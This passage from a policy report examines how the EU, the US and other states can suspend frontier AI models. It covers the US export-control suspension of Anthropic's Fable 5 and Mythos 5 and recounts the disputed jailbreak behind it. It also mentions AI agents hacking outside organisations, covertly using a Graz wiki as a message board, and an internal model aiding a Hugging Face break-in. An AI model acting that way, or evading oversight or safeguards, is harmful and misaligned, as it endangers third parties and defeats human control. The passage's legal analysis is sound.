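It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. In September, Cornelißen wrote that the first requests had gone mainly to companies with no informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission wouldn't say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under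 human direction’* that the Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient and sent them requests. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests later than most companies.

By early December 2026, there was no public report that the AI Office had begun an Article 92 evaluation or that the Commission had requested an Article 93 measure. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Cornelißen. Nothing public connects those tests to Article 92, so ENISA probably had access by agreement. The Office had therefore apparently gone no further than the first step, asking for information.

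### How quickly the Commission could act

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a national authority sends the AI Office proof that a public jailbreak lets almost anyone use a hosted American model to break into hospital networks. The provider disputes the danger and keeps the model on sale. The table compares an urgent order with the full procedure.

| Step | Minimum time in law | Urgent order | Full procedure |
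|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence reaches the AI Office** | None | Day 0 (11 January) | Day 0 (11 January) |
| **Provider answers an Article 91 request** | None | Skipped | Day 15 (26 January) |
| **Office consults the Board; Commission demands access** | None | Skipped | Day 18 (29 January) |
| **Provider opens access** | None | Skipped | Day 25 (5 February) |
| **Testers finish their evaluation** | None | After the order | Day 53 (5 March) |
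| **Provider finishes responding to the proposed measure** | 10 working days, unless urgent | After the order, by day 15 (26 January) | Day 70 (22 March) |
| **Commission adopts the measure** | None | Day 1 (12 January) | Day 71 (23 March) |
| **Provider withdraws the model** | The Commission sets the deadline | Day 2 (13 January) | Day 72 (24 March) |

In the full procedure, the provider has 10 working days to answer the information request and five to provide access, and the testers then have 20 working days. The law requires none of these periods, so the Commission could shorten them. It could also save about two weeks by going straight to an evaluation on grounds of systemic risk. Lawyers or officials could just as easily lengthen the procedure.

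The law sets no waiting period for an urgent order, so a withdrawal could happen as early as day 0. Day 2 is more realistic, because officials have to write the decision and the provider has to carry it out. It would take longer if the officials had not prepared for such a case.

The Commission would have two possible legal bases for the urgent order, and both have weaknesses. The implementing rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage. But it must first find a *prima facie* infringement, meaning that the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A successful jailbreak doesn't prove this, because a provider could have assessed the risk properly and still missed the attack.

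A provider could also challenge the interim power itself. The Commission created that power in rules on evaluations and fines, which the Act authorised it to write. The provider might argue that this authorisation didn't entitle the Commission to give itself a power to ban models before opening proceedings. The Commission would presumably reply that fines come too late to help in an emergency.

The alternative is an urgent Article 93 request to withdraw the model. The Commission can make one if withdrawal is necessary and appropriate, even without an infringement. But if the company refuses, the Commission has to go through the fine procedure. Suppose the Commission sends preliminary findings on Friday 15 January. The 21 days for a reply start on the next working day and end on a Sunday, so the company has until Monday 8 February. The Commission could impose a fine on 9 February (day 29)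 at the earliest, and the model could still be running then.

The fine wouldn't switch the model off either. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow until a company complies, but it sets no rate for them and doesn't clearly empower the Commission to impose them. A large developer with European customers and offices would probably obey long before this point, but a company with neither could ignore the request with few consequences.

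The full procedure is therefore slow, as critics of the Act say, and takes more than two months even on an optimistic schedule. The rules also provide a fast route for urgent cases, but the Commission has never used it. National authorities may also be slow to report problems. According to Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which body would be their single contact point for market surveillance, though the deadline was August 2025.

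### Too few evaluators

The evaluation unit's 36 staff may be too few. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Even if outside experts run many of the tests, the Office needs its own people to defend the results in court. Providers also have less reason to fear a government test if they expect it to take months to arrive.

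*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone isn't enough, because companies still largely decide what counts as safe, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. It proposes a public list of these choices so that the Office can see and compare them. The list would help with reading companies' documents, but the Commission would still have to decide for itself how many successful attacks amount to a "serious and substantiated concern". The Hungarian government has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, which might reveal problems earlier but would require even more staff.

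### Models that developers keep out of Europe

A developer can legally avoid the Act by not placing a model on the EU market. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, although its main complaint concerned data protection law. There is little public evidence so far that developers have withheld models to escape an Article 92 evaluation. A developer that did so would give up a very large market and would still have to answer questions about any other models it sells there.

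A model can affect Europe even if it is kept off the European market. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. An agent can reach a European server from anywhere. If a developer publishes a model's weights outside Europe, people in Europe will probably find a copy.

### Models used only inside a company

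The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that another article also excludes them from the Act's scope. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but these exclusions make it doubtful that it can evaluate a model still in research.

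The question directly affects the EU's first big case. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face break-in. According to Constantin, lawyers who doubt that the Act applies say the research exemption covers testing such a model.

Andrš argues that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. The best support for this view is that a company using an unreleased model every day to write code for its commercial products is doing more than research. Recital 97, part of the Act's introductory explanation, also supports it. The recital exempts a company's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. A break-in that exposed customers'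 data could affect those rights. But a recital guides the interpretation of the law and can't override the exemptions in the Act's articles.

The Commission may be able to avoid this argument for a while. It can ask a company how it secures and tests the models it already sells, and the answers may also show how it contains unreleased ones. But to test an internal model or stop its use, the Commission would probably have to defend its reading of the Act in court.

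## How the United States suspended two models in June 2026

In June 2026, the United States government cut off two frontier models within hours, although the country had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The government used export law, which officials had previously applied to AI mainly by controlling chip sales. Lawyers disagree about whether that law covers a model that people use over the internet.

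### From a voluntary preview to a ban

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for previewing new models. The order's text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency. Its director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model counts, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

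The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model dangerous only in biology wouldn't meet the threshold. The secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what worries the NSA, but developers also can't find out where the threshold is without asking.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The legal website Just Security pointed out that the order cites no statute that could have supported such a requirement. But the disclaimer applies only to the section about the preview scheme, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law ten days later without formally contradicting the order.

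Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. Fable 5 was a consumer model with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos was the company's cybersecurity line, which it offered to selected partners.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its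 other models stayed available.

The order, which the US government justified on security grounds, interrupted security tests by Britain's AISI. The institute was evaluating the two models when it lost access along with everyone else, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, so ordinary customers still had neither model. Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's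 Claude Fable 5*.

### What the jailbreak showed

The government didn't publicly explain its concern when it sent the letter. The fullest account of its case came from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) compares Sacks's account with Anthropic's.

According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export law when the company refused.

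Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much less alarming jailbreak. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, but Anthropic had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

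Both accounts could be partly right. A technique that finds minor flaws in one program may find serious ones in another. But defenders also ask models to find flaws every day so that they can repair them. Sacks's phrase implies that Fable 5 went further and helped make an attack work. Full transcripts would show whether it did, and how often.

A fairly simple experiment could have narrowed the disagreement. Testers could have given the same unfamiliar programs to Fable 5 with the jailbreak, Fable 5 without it, and GPT-5.5, and counted the working attacks each produced. If GPT-5.5 did as well as the jailbroken Fable 5, suspending Fable 5 would have protected few people, because attackers could have switched to GPT-5.5. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, which is hard to justify if Anthropic's comparison was correct.

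Amazon's reported involvement makes it more likely that the jailbreak was real, because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and would lose money from a false alarm. Its involvement provides little evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI, private firms and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

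That result is consistent with somebody finding a narrower jailbreak three days after launch. Anthropic had acknowledged that narrow jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to develop, and to detect successful attacks quickly by monitoring use. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate.

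There was no public standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model was withdrawn, so a good test result did not protect Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases. This is probably true if any narrow jailbreak is enough to have a model withdrawn, since every current model has them. It would be much less true if the rule covered only jailbreaks that produced working attacks on well-defended systems.

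Some observers suspected that the government wanted to punish Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, publicly welcomed the export order as proof that he had been right to exclude the company.

Judges have disagreed about the Pentagon's label. A federal judge in California ruled that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, not a response to a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). A divided appeals court in Washington later found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). These rulings concern military purchasing, so they don't establish why Commerce sent its letter.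 The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model two weeks later, which is some evidence against a personal motive.

### How export law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually controls an item by adding it to a public list, which can take months if BIS has to consult the industry.

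An "is informed" letter avoids this delay because it goes privately to one company and takes effect at once. In August 2022, BIS sent Nvidia one to control exports of some of its chips to China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, but had never used one this broadly.

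Commerce based the letter to Anthropic on two provisions:

- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)**, one of the BIS regulations, lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

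The military-intelligence rule fits the government's concern, but it is a weaker basis for the order itself. Chinese or Russian intelligence officers would plausibly want a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supports this concern. But the letter also covered Canadians, Britons and Norvians, and it didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

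The provision on emerging technologies has no obvious problem of this kind, but Commerce still had to show that a person who uses a model receives an export.

### Weights, answers and remote use

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, even though nothing has left the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to permanent US residents.

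Suppose a Norvian engineer on a temporary visa copies a model's weights at Anthropic's office in California. If the weights are controlled technology, the company has in effect exported them to Norvia. A doctor in Norvia who asks the same model to sort referrals gets an answer but not the weights.

Rozenshtein considers the government's legal authority plausible on its face, but distinguishes between controls on a model's weights, on its dangerous outputs and on any use of it. Controls on the weights fit that authority best, because the weights are the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which is much more sceptical of the order, agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology.

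A control on weights wouldn't have affected Fable 5's ordinary users, however. It would have stopped some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from working on the model, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak. The Biden administration had briefly put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in 2025.

The argument for controlling outputs is more inventive. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use certain items. The control list already includes some equipment and software for cyber attacks. If Fable 5's answer to a foreign user explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as technology, and sending it abroad might be an export.

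The Harvard essay objects that Commerce didn't write its letter this way. The letter named the two models but not particular outputs or the controlled items those outputs might help someone build. Most of the answers it would have blocked also didn't exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't by itself a release.

Under Rozenshtein's theory, the disagreement about the jailbreak also matters legally. If Anthropic's filters reliably blocked dangerous answers, a control on those answers would not justify stopping foreigners from using Fable 5 for harmless tasks, such as translating a letter. Commerce could justify a complete ban only as a precaution, by showing that the filters weren't good enough.

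The case for treating all remote use as an export is the weakest. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that companies had relied on them for years. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House presumably thought BIS didn't already have this power, though a court might give little weight to a bill that hasn't become law.

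Commerce could reply that remote users can copy a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that people can hardly read. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the rule on deemed exports still doesn't cover object code. The essay argues that access to a model therefore shouldn't count as a release just because the model can be distilled.

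The comparison isn't perfect, because a distilled model can be useful without reproducing the original's design. But distillation requires asking the original model a very large number of questions. The risk of distillation is therefore a much better reason to limit bulk use, or use by companies suspected of copying, than to ban a Canadian who asks ten questions a day.

Anthropic might also have used an exemption for published software. According to the Harvard essay, this is plausible because Fable 5 was so widely available. This argument seems weaker than the others, since Anthropic had given the public access to the model without publishing the model itself.

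The exemption matters more for open-weight models. BIS generally can't restrict software that its owner has made public and allowed others to pass on. Preventing a company from publishing weights could also violate its constitutional right to free speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that prevented people from publishing encryption software. A court might treat weights differently, because they instruct a computer and humans can't read them. Even so, the power used to remove Fable 5 in an evening would probably be of little use against an American model that people had already downloaded.

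On the whole, the critics have the better argument about ordinary remote use. An order limited to the weights and to answers that helped foreigners build specific controlled tools would have been easier to defend, and would have left most customers with a working model.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, challenged the order on 23 June. It builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers and relies on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada, so they were among the people the letter targeted. Legion described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it couldn't recover ground lost to competitors during the suspension.

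In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, the company asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block while the case continued. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, and that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic controls. That protection comes from the law on emergency economic powers, so applying it to an export order would require a further legal argument.

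Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed its complaint, which left no active order for a court to cancel. Courts often dismiss such cases, but they sometimes let them continue if the government could easily do the same thing again. Anthropic wasn't a party to the lawsuit. It had complied with the order within hours and was negotiating with the administration. Negotiation may have looked like a quicker way to get its models back.

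### Other American powers over developers

Export law was one of several powers the government could have tried. The Institute for Law and AI reviewed them in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. It concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

| Authority | Reach | Limit |
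|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act** | The President can demand information from companies, put defence contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. | Presidents have used it to increase production rather than stop it, and had not used the allocation power since the Cold War. |
| **Emergency economic powers** | After declaring an emergency that comes largely from abroad, the President can block transactions involving foreign countries or nationals. | The law exempts "informational materials", and it is unclear whether these include weights. |
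| **Consumer protection** | The Federal Trade Commission can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and in some settlements it has made companies delete models built on illegally collected data. | The commission has to proceed case by case and has little experience with national-security risks. |
| **Federal contracts** | The President can probably require AI suppliers to the government to follow safety rules. | A developer can avoid the rules by giving up the contracts. |
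| **Communications Act, section 606(c)** | In a war or national emergency, the President might be able to close data centres as "devices" that emit radio waves. | No president has used the power this way, and a court might not accept the argument. |

The version of the Defense Production Act in the memo was due to expire in September 2025, so the government could use it in 2026 only if Congress had renewed it.

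The emergency economic powers come closest to what Commerce did. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Treasury has experience restricting remote use. But according to the Harvard essay, these powers are an even weaker basis for the order than export law. They exempt informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

None of these powers offers a quick and legally secure way to stop Americans from using an American model, and export law doesn't clearly do so either. The June letter targeted foreigners, and American customers lost access to the models only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign ones. If the company could have checked nationality reliably, any American with an account would still have been able to use a dangerous jailbreak.

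### Approval without a licence

The June order also affected companies it was not addressed to. On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news". By 8 July the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

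The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two cases as parts of one system. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval, but the company had just seen the government remove the models of its competitor Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of President Trump, but it accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review, and mentions the proposed AI Kill Switch Act as an early attempt.

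The White House is right that participation is voluntary in the sense that Executive Order 14409 contains no penalty for refusing. But a company that refuses a request could still receive an "is informed" letter, and if Sacks is right, Anthropic received one after refusing.

In July, the White House also took control of the companies' lists of early-access partners through a programme called Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web. The June order had included choosing partners jointly, so the change may have surprised the companies less than it surprised their customers.

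The administration finished the preview framework by the deadline of 1 August but didn't publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials wouldn't disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for its release by September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules that some smaller competitors hadn't read.

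The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) again described the arrangement as de facto licensing. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are one person's argument. His unanswered questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An answer to the second question would help explain why the White House briefly tried to keep new models from AISI in September.

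"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, but an ordinary licensing system gives companies more protection, normally through published criteria, a deadline for the decision and some way to appeal. American developers could not count on any of these. But they also avoided a formal law, which might have left less room for negotiation, and this may be one reason they complained so little.

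### The NSA and cryptography research

In December 2026, the New York Times reported that the government had also tried to influence research inside the companies. According to unnamed sources, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages, and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story.

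*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused.

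On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they announced no pause.

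The statement doesn't mention the reported request, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies therefore seem to have opposed a long pause, although they may have stopped some work for a time. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

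VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and likens the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". His article doesn't identify the models or explain what was wrong with them. If he is right, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are unusual mainly because their suspension became public. Other governments waiting for a new American model may be unable to tell whether the developer has delayed it for commercial reasons or the NSA has found a danger that their hospitals should know about.

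## Suspending a foreign model under laws not written for AI

Most importing countries lack an equivalent of the EU's AI Act and the hold over developers that the US government used in June 2026, but they do have privacy regulators, rules on illegal content and national-security laws. Between 2023 and 2026, Italy, South Korea, Indonesia and Malaysia used such laws to interrupt foreign AI services, usually within days.

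### Five interruptions

The table lists the main facts of each case. A VPN, or virtual private network, makes a user appear to be in another country.

| Case | Legal ground | Time to act | What stopped | What people could still use | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, Italy, 2023** | Data protection | 10 days after a data leak | ChatGPT for users in Italy | VPNs; Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model | Service returned after 29 days |
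| **DeepSeek, Italy, 2025** | Data protection | 2 days after a request for information | Lawful processing of Italian users' data; app downloads | Installed apps; the website, at least for some users; open weights | Order had no end date |
| **DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025** | Data protection | 15 days after the regulator's first questions | New app downloads | Installed apps; the website; open weights | Downloads resumed after 72 days |
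| **Grok, Indonesia, 2026** | Rules on prohibited online content | About two weeks after reports of abuse spread | Grok | VPNs; the social network X | Conditional return after 22 days |
| **Grok, Malaysia, 2026** | Communications law | 8 days after the regulator's first notice | Grok | VPNs; X | Service returned after 12 days |

The first case began on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users other people's chat titles and payment details. On 30 March, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It relied on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which lets national authorities temporarily ban such processing. The Garante didn't have to test the model, because its objections were that OpenAI hadn't told people properly how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training models on it, and didn't check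 users' ages.

OpenAI carried out the order by blocking Italian users itself. To resume service, it published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and asked users to confirm their age. None of this changed what the model could do. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days after the interruption began, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains part of the recovery.

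OpenAI had no EU office in March 2023, so any national authority could act against it. It has since based its European business in Ireland, and the Irish regulator now leads on most GDPR cases against it. Another country's authority can still act alone in an emergency, but only on its own territory and for up to three months. A developer can therefore deal with fewer regulators by opening an EU office.

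On 28 January 2025 the Garante gave the Chinese company DeepSeek 20 days to explain what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek took the opposite approach to OpenAI, replying that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante issued its order two days after its request, by which time the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The two sides announced no settlement like OpenAI's in the following months.

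Berlin's data-protection commissioner had similar trouble with the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June 2025 the commissioner reported its app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two American companies to decide whether Germans could download it.

South Korea's privacy commission achieved more by negotiating. It found that DeepSeek's privacy policy fell short of Korean law and that the app sent data to a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek admitted that it had neglected Korean law and accepted a recommendation to stop new downloads on 15 February, so the commission did not have to test whether it would obey an order. DeepSeek then revised its policy and stopped the transfers, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

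Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. Malaysia's communications regulator restricted it the next day, after sending X and xAI two notices and deciding that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse. X announced limits on editing pictures of real people, and both governments restored access after receiving assurances.

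In both cases, the company changed what its AI would do for users. Other governments were also pressing it, so the changes were not due to Indonesia and Malaysia alone.

### Dangers that these laws miss

In all five cases, the regulator's law already covered the problem, which was either misuse of personal data or illegal images. Such laws are much harder to apply to a model that helps with a cyber attack. Suppose a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into Norvia's hospitals. The criminal has broken the law, and the hospitals may have failed to protect their patients' records. But the developer may have handled all personal data correctly, even though its model helped the criminal.

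Norvia's privacy regulator could order the hospitals to stop sending referrals to the model. This would keep patient data away from a model that an attacker might hijack, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using their own accounts on the same model to attack the hospitals.

Instructions for making a nerve agent contain no personal data either, and in many countries they aren't clearly illegal content. A very broad content law might cover them. Indonesia's rules, for example, forbid online services from spreading anything that breaks Indonesian law or disturbs public order. But a law that broad also lets ministers block political speech, which is a strong reason against adopting one to control dangerous models.

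Loss of control is even further from what these laws cover. A model may escape from a test on the developer's own computers before anyone in Norvia can use it. Until it reaches a Norvian system, there may be no Norvian user, data or image on which to base an order.

A regulator might be tempted to find a privacy violation and use it to suspend a model that officials fear for other reasons. A court could cancel the order if it found that the regulator had used its power for the wrong purpose. The developer could also fix the privacy problem, and the regulator would then have to allow the model back with its dangerous abilities unchanged.

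One advantage of these laws over the AI Act is that regulators have used their urgent powers and know how they work. The Garante took only two days to act against DeepSeek, mainly because it could issue an order on the basis of an inadequate answer, without having to establish how dangerous the model was.

### Britain's existing powers and the cyber bill

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before it goes on sale, and can't order anyone to stop using one. Other British regulators could issue orders like those above. The Information Commissioner can ban unlawful data processing, and the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026. But these powers leave the same gaps as the Italian and Malaysian ones.

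The government's closest equivalent to a national-security power over models is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025. The bill extends existing security duties for essential services to data centres above a certain size and to companies that manage other organisations' IT. Ministers told the House of Lords that these companies have deep access to their customers' systems, according to Hansard, the parliamentary record.

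Clause 43 lets a minister direct a regulated organisation to do, or stop doing, something for reasons of national security. In August 2026 the government proposed a further power, which Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, described as a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) contains the proposed text. A "vendor-related direction" would work as follows:

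1. Parliament approves regulations naming the organisations, or types of organisation, that can receive directions. They must already be regulated, carry on an essential activity or provide essential goods or services. There is a faster procedure for urgent cases.
2. The minister decides that an organisation's use of another company's product creates, or could create, a risk to national security. The minister must also consider the direction necessary and proportionate.
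3. The minister consults the organisation and the vendor, unless this is impractical or would itself harm national security.
4. The direction names the vendor and the product. It can forbid the organisation to use the product, or require it to remove, disable or modify it within a reasonable period.

The vendor can be based anywhere, so a minister could order British power companies to stop using a hosted American model. The minister would not have to ask a court first or prove that the developer had broken any law. Britain did something similar in October 2022, when it used a telecoms law to order 35 network operators to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

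However, the direction would bind only the customer, so the developer could keep selling the model to everyone else. A bigger problem is that the wording of the second step requires the risk to come from the organisation's own use of the product. A hospital meets this condition if it uses a model that has a hidden backdoor or follows instructions an attacker has planted in a document. An attack from outside by criminals using the model doesn't qualify, because the danger doesn't come from the hospital's own use of it. A British minister with Norvia's problem probably couldn't use the power.

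A minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal that a direction exists. In February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions that the government had redacted. The minister answered "Yes", but Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later in a point of order (Hansard, 2026). Without such scrutiny, the public might never learn that the government considered a widely used model dangerous.

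Several peers wanted the bill to deal with AI directly. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates, mainly to find out whether the government thought it already covered generative models. Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting AISI set safety standards, inspect frontier systems, and suspend or restrict those that failed. AISI could have used these powers only when a system endangered the networks behind essential services. His clause would have covered Norvia's hospital problem, but probably not a model whose only dangerous ability was helping someone make a biological weapon.

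Others wanted an emergency power, such as the shutdown clause NC12 in Sobel, *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The headline of Kelly (2026), *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, gives one common reply, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. This is reasonable, but it's an argument for having a replacement for foreign models as well as the power to suspend them.

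In October the government made a partial concession to its critics. The Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including systems that escape human oversight, and look at how to report near misses. A week later the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow.

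Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company used a foreign model, the bill could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. In her view, the government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish it if it refused. The two descriptions are compatible, because ministers could take a wide power and first use it for something modest. If Smith is right, Britain would be able to compel testing, which AISI can't do now, but that power wouldn't let it suspend public access to a model.

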